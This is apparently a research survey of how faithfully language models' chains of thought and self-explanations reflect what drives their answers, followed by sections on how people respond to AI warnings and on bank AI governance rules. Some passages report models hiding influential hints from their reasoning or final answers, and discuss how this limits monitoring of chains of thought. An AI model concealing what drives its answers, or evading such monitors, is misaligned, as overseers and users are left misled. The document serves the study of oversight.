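A hint test adds a suggestion to the prompt and checks whether the model mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their finding that features such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert changed models' answers without appearing in the chain of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

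Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Suppose a model first answers B. The prompt then adds that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D, which is wrong. If the model switches to D, Young counts the hint as having influenced it, and a judge checks whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Other hints used a claim that the model had chosen D in an earlier conversation, or an answer key that listed D.

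The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, found that they acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of its cases, nearly twice the earlier figure, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed since.

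Some of the apparent omissions may be answers that changed for a reason other than the hint, because the test compares only one run without the hint and one with it. This matters most for hints that rarely change the answer. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers and had the lowest acknowledgement rate, 35.5%.

Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and the final answer separately. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, but the final answer in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, though final answers are also much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

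### How the judge affects the result

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), a companion paper, scored the same 10,276 cases in other ways. One method counted any reasoning that matched certain keywords as an acknowledgement and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. It found acknowledgements in 82.6% of cases. Keyword matching alone found them in 74.4% of cases according to the results by model, although the results by hint type imply about 82%.

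| Hint | Keywords and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The methods differ mainly because keywords detect whether the hint is mentioned, while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. If a chain of thought noted the professor's opinion but then derived D from chemistry alone, the keyword method would count this as acknowledging the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 might not. The choice of method also changes how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first with keywords and the panel but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how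 acknowledgement was judged.

### What an omitted hint means

An explanation that leaves out a cause may be incomplete rather than false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse the two, because no short text can describe everything that influenced an answer. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then examined whether more attempts would bring the hint out. If c of n sampled chains of thought mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k chosen at random does so is

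faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two of ten mention the hint, the value is 0.20 for one attempt and 0.78 for five. With the hint about a professor, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the two other small models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra attempts made little difference.

This is weak evidence that the omissions are harmless. The measure can't fall as k rises. A model that mentioned the hint in 13% of its attempts at every question would score 0.89 with k = 16, but a user normally reads only one explanation.

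Their second experiment is more persuasive. It separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning:

direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, original reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, new reasoning) − P(hinted answer | no hint, original reasoning)

The new reasoning is what the model writes when it sees the hint. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 0.10. Adding the hint but keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Swapping in the new reasoning without the hint instead raises it to 0.40, an indirect effect of 0.30. With the hint about a professor, the indirect effect differed from zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the hint. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in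 *Thought Branches*, likewise found that unmentioned hints have a subtle, cumulative influence on the reasoning, which persists after the hint is removed.

The reasoning in these cases helps produce the answer, but a reader still can't tell from the text whether the professor's opinion changed it. Zaman and Srivastava's judge was also poor at identifying mentions of the hint, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated their comparisons with other faithfulness tests on cases where no word of the hint appeared, and their conclusions held.

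Omissions matter especially to people who monitor chains of thought for misbehaviour, because they can act only on what the text contains. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor's, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

### Editing or cutting the reasoning

Another group of tests changes the chain of thought itself. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about how to improve one's health, with options that include a business trip and a spa trip. The prompt supplies the fact that rest is good for health. Suppose the model writes, "Rest is good for health. A spa trip is restful. A business trip is not," and chooses the spa. The table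 shows how each test would apply.

| Change | Example | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop after the first sentence | The answer becomes less probable |
| Insert a mistake and let the model continue | "A business trip is restful" | The answer becomes less probable |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | "..." | The answer becomes less probable |
| Reword the beginning and let the model continue | "Resting improves health" | The probability stays the same |
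| Train the model to forget what one step relies on | That spa trips are restful | The answer changes |

Lanham and colleagues devised the first four tests in 2023. They recorded only whether the answer changed, but Sun and colleagues measure how much its probability changes. If cutting the reasoning lowers the probability of "spa trip" from 0.90 to 0.55, the score is 0.35.

A low score may mean that the model ignored its written reasoning, or that it can carry out the same steps internally on an easy question, in which case the text could be accurate even though the model didn't need it. Long chains of thought are also repetitive. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that models could recover the right answer from the remaining steps even when researchers altered an important one. Macar and colleagues address this repetition by deleting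 a statement, generating the continuation many times, and counting how many attempts it takes before the deleted idea stops coming back. Statements that set out a plan were hard to remove, but removing them had large effects.

A high score can also be misleading. The answer may become less probable only because half a sentence or a row of dots is an unusual input, which is also a problem in deletion tests of feature attribution.

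Some tests examine each reasoning step separately. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) stops the reasoning after a step, adds "The final result is", and records the answer. It then makes small changes to the numbers in the step or in the text before it and checks whether the answer still matches. It calls steps with almost no effect "decorative". *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found signs of padding in late steps on tasks where the model settles on an answer early, but not on hard mathematics and science questions, where cutting the late steps apparently removed useful computation.

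### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do next. In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and the record of a similar patient, and predicts the first model's verdict on that patient. It makes one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The measure is normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

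NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove 10 of the 30 points of error, and the NSG is 33%. A negative NSG means the explanations make predictions worse.

The test covered 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on health, business and ethics. In most pairs, the second case was a real record that differed from the first in one or two attributes, such as age or blood pressure. Every model's explanations improved the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points when averaged over five predictors. The NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across models. It was 6% on moral dilemmas and 43% on diabetes.

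Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors were wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, although anyone who had accepted the stated principle would have predicted that it would go straight again.

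Predictions might improve because any sensible explanation helps, regardless of which model writes it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that gave the same answer but came from another family. The table shows the NSG for each family's three leading models.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
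| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, a model's own explanations helped more than those from other models, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the other models' explanations provided 88–95% of the benefit. Models trained on similar text may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one model's explanation can be accurate for another. Only the remaining two to four points of the gain are evidence of self-knowledge.

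### Objections to testing self-explanations

In a July 2026 position paper, however, Herrewijnen and colleagues call self-explanations "questionably faithful". They argue that the existing tests don't suit self-explanations because the tests rely on three assumptions that language models violate.

Tests of whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning can rely on three assumptions that do not always hold. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Yet a single model can give different answers and explanations when it runs twice on the same prompt. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if its reasoning about them is similar, but removing a comma can be enough to change an answer. The third is that each part of the input contributes independently, so removing an important part should change the output. But models sometimes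 predict the sentiment of a text correctly even after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

These objections apply most directly to tests that delete or alter words. The position paper lists the study by Mayne and colleagues among earlier work but doesn't discuss its results, and it excludes prediction tests in a footnote. The two papers therefore disagree less directly than their conclusions suggest.

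The prediction test also addresses some of the objections. Its cases are mostly real records, and its main results held when the researchers reworded the prompts. They also measured random variation by calculating the NSG of an ideal predictor that always chose a model's most common answer. This predictor scored 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with about 35% for the real explanations, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

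A harder problem is that an explanation can predict behaviour without describing its cause. If a model adds numbers using a helix but says that it carries the one, its explanation would let an observer predict every correct sum, and would get a high NSG despite being unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues show that self-explanations help predict how a model will answer similar questions. Their results don't show that the explanations describe how the model works, or that they would remain informative if a model had a reason to conceal something.

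Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, and judging them partly by whether they help people make decisions. But they state that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness. They recommend that such tests use repeated runs and measure sensitivity to wording separately.

### Whether the tests agree

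These tests often disagree about the same explanation, which suggests that they don't all measure the same property. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced them with dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one, which makes those chains of thought faithful by this second test. For Llama-3.2-3B, they could also test some of the chains that had failed the hint test by making the model forget a step, and at least half of these passed.

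In *A Causal Lens*, the same researchers checked seven tests against explanations whose faithfulness they had tried to control. They gave two copies of a model different false facts that lead to the same answer. For example, if one copy is told that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer, both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "No, she is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. A good test should score the faithful explanation higher, which guessing would do half the time.

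No test beat guessing on every task with both models. Replacing the reasoning with dots picked the faithful explanation 82% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B on simple facts, but only 28% of the time for Gemma-2-9B. Rewording was the most reliable test, scoring significantly above 50% in five of eight comparisons. Tests with only yes-or-no results scored below 8%, mostly because they gave both explanations the same result, which counted as a failure. Giving the models false facts also didn't always work, particularly in questions about capital cities, so some of the explanations treated as faithful may not have been.

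Other comparisons also found weak agreement. On logic questions, *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) reports kappa values between −0.15 and 0.30 for five tests that alter the reasoning or the options, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared its own measures with a ranking of two models by what they verbalised, and one measure reversed the order. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), which mainly examines feature attribution, such conflicts arise because "faithfulness" doesn't fully specify how an explanation should relate to a model, and each test fills in the missing details differently.

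Sun and colleagues studied conflicts between tests by training models to do well on one and measuring the effect on others. Training on one of the four tests that edit the written reasoning improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons. But training models to respond to inserted mistakes lowered the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model does well on the mistake test by changing its answer and on the rewording test by keeping it.

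Training on the test that makes a model forget a step improved scores on the other tests more consistently, in 47 of 55 comparisons. These experiments used multiple-choice questions and models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The forgetting test is hard to apply to mathematics or code, because making a model forget a number or an operator in one step can disrupt its work on unrelated problems.

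## How people respond to warnings and explanations

A warning or an explanation reduces harm only if someone reads it, gives it the right weight and corrects the mistake. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a detector flags 80 of them. A reviewer who checks half of the flagged errors and recognises three-quarters of those as mistakes will correct 30, leaving 70 uncorrected. A better detector would help, but so would a display that led people to check more carefully. Researchers have tested many such displays, and several changed how much people trusted a model without helping them tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

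### Trust in fluent answers

Without a warning, readers can judge an answer only by its content and style. In a 2026 experiment at Radboud University, people rated chatbot conversations that varied in fluency and in whether they contained hallucinations. The university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* reports that they rated an eloquent system that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. This doesn't prove that they overlooked the errors, since they may have noticed some but liked the style enough to make up for them. The ratings also don't show whether people would act on the false information.

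Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that conversational style has a similar effect. The more conversational a chatbot was, the more people trusted it, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong", as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Sundar suggests that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. But in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a chatbot's politeness made them less susceptible to its errors.

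### Confidence labels and uncertain wording

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence indicators help. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about plant care, physics or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The wrong answer on labetalol, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Some participants saw no indicator and some saw only sources. The rest saw high or low confidence, expressed as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence about how far sources agreed. Both levels appeared with both right and wrong answers, so some participants saw a helpful signal and others a misleading one.

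Participants then rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw a confidence level, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Answers shown with high confidence also averaged 3.77, and those with low confidence 3.62. The stated confidence therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, though both effects were small. The researchers found no sign that the stated confidence had less influence when it was misleading.

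Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. Average trust fell by 0.57 points among those who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because the label led them to expect a correct answer. Trust may also have fallen more in the high-confidence group because the label had raised it beforehand. The experiment measured opinions of a screenshot, and participants had no sources to open and no decision to make.

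People also disagree about what a confidence figure means. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reader who interprets 85% this way will check less than one who expects 15 wrong answers in every 100.

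The wording of a warning matters too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. In a study of 24 people at Aalborg University, confident wording raised trust overall, but some participants became sceptical when the chatbot seemed too sure of itself and couldn't support its answers.

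### Over-reliance, under-reliance and highlighted words

Over-reliance is accepting a model's wrong answer, and under-reliance is rejecting its right answer. A warning may reduce one and increase the other. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an output reduced over-reliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. Studies therefore need to report separately how people respond to right and wrong answers.

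Villavicencio and colleagues compared four displays with 192 people, split equally among them. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with two options. Before answering each one, they read an answer by GPT-4o-mini, which was wrong half the time, and they could follow links in it or search Google. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and the fourth saw a red highlight on each word that was darker for less probable words.

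| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Accuracy of participants' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty information | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score per answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| One score per reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays improved accuracy, and the differences in the last column could be due to chance. Readers agreed with the model about six points more often when words were highlighted, whether the model was right or wrong, so the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. Readers may have assumed that any word without a highlight had been checked. Some highlights may also have marked uncertainty about wording rather than facts.

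The effects cancelled out because the model was wrong half the time. If it were right 90% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, their accuracy would be about 84% with highlighted words and 79% without. But someone who accepted every answer would score 90%. A display can therefore improve overall accuracy just by making people defer more to a model that is usually right, while making them worse at catching its errors.

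Participants who saw scores for reasoning steps checked answers less often. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They searched more than twice as often when the model was wrong (34%) as when it was right (16%), so the scores may have helped them choose which answers to check. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers. Evidence on these questions was hard to find, and one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the questions right.

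The scores were often overconfident on wrong answers. The researchers kept them that way because current methods have the same fault, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to accurate warnings. The displays also differed in how they calculated and presented uncertainty, so the level of detail may not explain all the differences between groups.

### When highlights are wrong

To test the effect of wrong highlights, *The Performance–Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (2026) reversed the hallucination labels on 10 of 20 texts, then quizzed people on what they had learned from reading them. The results suggest that unreliable highlights can hinder readers, even though the instructions had warned them that the highlights were imperfect. The evidence is weak because everyone saw the reversed labels last and the comparison used different texts, so tiredness or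 harder material could have had the same effect.

Highlights can also mark the facts that support an answer instead of its doubtful parts. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and worked faster when the answers had such highlights. They may not have checked the answers any better, because accepting an answer usually takes less time than finding its mistake. *HoT* also cites earlier work in which good highlights saved people time and poor ones made them less accurate.

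### Sources and search results

People seem to prefer evidence to confidence figures. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots, and about 95% said they checked answers at least sometimes. They mostly searched online or looked at the sources provided, and seldom asked the chatbot how confident it was. However, these are self-reports, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research showing that users rarely check answers systematically.

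Sources can help people catch errors if people read them. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources became better at deciding when to rely on an answer, though some over-reliance remained. Providing sources also made people more confident in their own answers. Warren and colleagues also review studies that found people often don't open links and engage more with evidence shown in the interface, for instance under a dropdown button. The people Warren and colleagues interviewed preferred extracts that showed which part of a source supported a claim.

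*Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that web search results helped people detect hallucinations. Participants then rated the system lower because they had learned that its output was inaccurate. This gives developers an incentive to leave out features that expose errors, since such features may make a product less popular. Liao and Sundar found that verification tools made people more sceptical of a chatbot's information. This scepticism helps people reject wrong answers but can also lead them to reject correct ones.

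Citations can do harm when readers don't open them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that people tend to trust answers with references even when the references are invented or irrelevant. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations raised trust although they gave little support to the answer. When Onweller and colleagues tested leading models, they found many such citations, so readers are likely to encounter them.

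### Written explanations

A written explanation gives readers reasons they can examine, but it may also persuade them to accept a wrong answer. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on AI advice without improving the decisions they reached with the AI. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people often found a model's self-explanations persuasive even when its answer was wrong. The prediction tests by Mayne and colleagues don't show whether self-explanations help people, because language models made the predictions.

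In an MIT Media Lab experiment, nearly 600 people judged whether news headlines were true and then received feedback from an AI system. Deceptive explanations made people believe false headlines more than they did without AI, and could be more persuasive than accurate explanations. Readers evidently can't rely on how convincing an explanation sounds. The experiment tested deliberate deception, however, and explanations that are wrong by accident may be less convincing.

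One remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people must think before they accept its advice. For example, a radiologist might have to record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reports that such designs may reduce over-reliance but require more effort. A company that introduced AI to save its staff time may be reluctant to adopt them.

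### Alarm fatigue

People who see many false alarms may start to ignore alarms or check them less carefully, which is known as alarm fatigue. This is a risk with detectors when errors are rare. In the earlier example with 50 wrong answers in 1,000, a reviewer would have to examine 135 flagged answers to find 40 errors. At three minutes each, this would take nearly seven hours, or about ten minutes per error found. A reviewer who learns that most flags are false has good reason to spend less time on each, but will then miss some real errors.

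There is little direct evidence of how alert fatigue affects people who review the output of language models. *ConceptRM* (2026), which presents a way to filter AI-written comments on code, describes alert fatigue among programmers who receive too many trivial or mistaken comments. It also warns that junior developers may accept wrong suggestions, while senior ones spend considerable effort disproving them. These accounts are plausible, but they are not measurements of the problem.

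Research on weather warnings is mixed. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) cites one study in which a US county's actual false alarm rate predicted how people responded to warnings, but not how many false alarms they thought there had been. Another study it cites found that fears of a "cry wolf" effect may be exaggerated. Tornado warnings are rare and the danger is obvious, though, whereas a reviewer may see dozens of flags a day, mostly for minor errors. The experiments on AI displays were too short to settle whether people tire of false alarms. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, sessions averaged about 24 minutes, including a tutorial and questionnaires.

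### From paid participants to professionals

Most of these findings come from studies of students or online panel members. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job so that participants would rely on the AI and its uncertainty cues instead of their own knowledge. A doctor would probably have caught some errors that these participants accepted. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that technical terms may convince a layperson to accept flawed reasoning that a doctor would notice.

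Professionals' working conditions also differ from those in the experiment, which put links and a search panel next to every answer. This may have encouraged people to check more than they would at work. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* notes that people often rely on trust instead of checking when they are short of time, as many doctors and lawyers are. On the other hand, professionals are responsible for the outcome, whereas the participants, as *Catch Me if You Search* acknowledges, had no personal reason to find the right answer.

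The error rates from these experiments therefore cannot safely be applied to a hospital or law firm. A better guide to what might go wrong is the finding that misleading labels can influence people as much as accurate ones, though professionals who know the subject well may resist misleading labels more. An organisation could find out how its own staff respond by testing a display on them for several weeks, using answers with a realistic share of errors and counting both the wrong answers they accept and the right ones they reject.

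## How governance programmes use detection and explanation

An organisation that uses language models usually needs a governance programme, meaning a set of rules, tests and records for deciding which systems to use and keeping control of them. Banks have run such programmes for years, because supervisors expect them to test the statistical models they use to estimate risks and losses. Within a programme, a detector's score or an explanation is useful only if it informs a decision, such as whether to release a system or withhold an answer.

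### One assistant from inventory to audit

Suppose a bank plans a chat assistant that answers customers' questions about accounts, cards and mortgages. Software retrieves passages from the bank's product documents and sends them, with the question, to a language model that the bank licenses from another company. The table shows this invented system at each of seven steps.

| Step | Detector or explanation used | Decision it informs |
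|---|---|---|
| Inventory | None yet, but the entry records the bank's access to the model | Which detectors and explanations are possible |
| Risk tier | None; staff judge the harm a wrong answer could do | How strict the tests and reviews must be |
| Metric and threshold | A groundedness classifier, compared with staff labels | Which error rate to accept and which answers to withhold |
| Test before release | Staff labels, plus attribution for the wrong answers | Whether to release the assistant and what to repair first |
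| Monitoring | The classifier on every answer, staff labels on a random sample | Whether to withhold an answer or suspend the assistant |
| Incident handling | Claim checks on similar answers, and altered passages | Which customers need a correction and what to change |
| Audit record | Stored scores, labels and test results | Whether the controls worked as intended |

The inventory already rules out some methods. The bank can't read the licensed model's activations, so it can't train a probe on them or draw an attribution graph. It could still use a classifier such as LettuceDetect, which needs only the documents, the question and the answer.

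The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, suggests that banks assigning a risk tier consider the consequences of failure, the authority given to the system and the degree of human oversight. These matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By the same reasoning, an assistant that quotes the charge for repaying a mortgage early needs more testing than one that gives branch opening hours. If the assistant also refused loans, the bank would need a way to give applicants reasons.

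### Thresholds and the test before release

A bank that uses a language model to answer customers' questions needs two thresholds. The first is the highest error rate it will accept, for instance 1% of answers containing a claim that conflicts with its current documents. The second is the classifier score above which the software withholds an answer and refers the customer to staff. The bank can use labelled answers to estimate how many errors and false alarms each possible score threshold would produce, but the acceptable error rate depends on the harm an error would do, which no detector can measure.

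If staff check 300 randomly chosen test answers and find no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate on such questions is below 1%. An assistant with a 1% error rate would pass this test only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers without an error. A classifier can't simply replace the staff's checks, because the errors it misses would make the assistant look better than it is. Published benchmark scores can't replace them either, because scores depend heavily on the benchmark.

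Some banks also run a second model in parallel and compare its answers with the first model's. The comparison can catch some of the errors that the first model repeats every time. Michael Hsu, who headed the OCC until February 2025, lists this practice among those of leading institutions in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025).

### Monitoring and incidents

Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 100 are wrong, and the classifier flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. The classifier would flag 575 answers a day, 495 of them correct. Reviewing each for three minutes would take nearly 29 hours of staff time a day. The bank might instead have the software withhold all 575 answers and show the customer the relevant document.

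Staff can't tell from the flags alone how many errors the classifier missed. To estimate the number, they have to label a random sample of the other 9,425 answers. One error in a sample of 500 would give an estimate of about 19 missed errors a day, but the 95% confidence interval would run from less than one to about 105, so the bank would need to combine samples from many days. The labels also help staff interpret a fall in the number of flags. The assistant may have become more accurate, or the supplier may have updated the model and made its errors harder for the classifier to detect.

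Suppose a customer complains that the assistant quoted an early repayment charge of 1% when the correct figure is 2%. The bank looks up the stored prompt and finds a passage from an old leaflet that gives 1%. To test whether the leaflet caused the error, staff change its figure to 3% and run the prompt several times. If the assistant now answers 3%, the bank should withdraw the leaflet. If it still answers 1%, the figure probably comes from another passage or from the model's training, and withdrawing the leaflet may not help. Staff could also ask the assistant for its reasons, but they would have to test any explanation it gives. They can then run a claim check on earlier answers to find other customers who received the wrong figure.

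The audit record needs to include the answers, the retrieved passages, the model version and the thresholds in use, so that someone can repeat the leaflet test months later.

### NIST's guidance on confabulation

The final version of NIST's voluntary guidance on generative AI, NIST AI 600-1, was published in July 2024 and treats confabulations as a natural result of the models' design. The April 2024 draft had called them "not an inherent flaw of language models themselves" and attributed them to training that involves predicting the next word. The final version is a better basis for a governance programme, because it gives a bank no reason to expect the next model to be free of errors.

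The final version suggests measurements that match several steps in the example. It recommends that organisations compare output with known facts, using both people and automated methods, and "review and verify sources and citations" before release and during monitoring. It also advises against judging a system by narrow or anecdotal tests. Its methods for explaining outputs include gradient-based attribution, removing parts of the input, altering prompts, using simpler substitute models and analysing embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent text. The guidance doesn't set an acceptable error rate or establish that these methods give faithful explanations.

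In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order under which NIST wrote the guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called on NIST to revise the underlying risk framework by removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those deletions would not in themselves change the advice on testing for confabulation.

### US bank guidance after SR 11-7

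From 2011 the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote together. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, compares it with guidance from other countries. Under such guidance, banks are typically expected to document a model's assumptions and limits, have independent staff validate it, and monitor it in use. Few of the documents mention explainability, but it is hard to judge whether a model is conceptually sound without some understanding of how it works.

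On 17 April 2026 US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the guidance excludes generative AI because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't cover the assistant. It is not enforceable, and the regulators expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* points out that supervisors can still criticise a bank if its weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaches of the law.

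The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Under a footnote in the guidance, quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, banks are to rely on their own risk management when choosing controls for tools the guidance doesn't cover, so the bank in the example must set its own tests and thresholds. The regulators acknowledge that they have more to do. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes an OCC report that names "lack of explainability" and validation among the challenges of advanced AI. It also notes that the agencies plan to request information on banks' use of advanced AI.

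The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 by issuing a framework for examiners, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, including customer-service chatbots. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may classify risk using factors including explainability, reversibility and the effect on customers. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare but harmful failures as well as average performance. The framework indicates what examiners may ask about but creates no new requirements.

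Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

Some regulators abroad are stricter. Under guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a bank must not consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the bank fully understands it. Taken literally, this rule would exclude any licensed language model. In a UK survey they also cite, half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

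### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its most detailed duties concern systems it classes as high-risk, such as AI that assesses people's credit. A bank's assistant that only answers questions about fees would probably not be high-risk, but the bank would still have to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system. That duty comes from Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

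Four articles bear directly on detection and explanation. In the Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses a system, such as the bank.

| Article | Key wording | What could help a bank or its supplier comply |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The design must "enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately" | Error rates for each kind of question, and attributions that have passed faithfulness tests |
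| 14 | Overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output | Warnings tested on the staff who will see them |
| 15 | Systems need "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" | Labelled tests before release and during use |
| 86 | People may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in certain decisions | Records of the procedure and tested reasons for the result |

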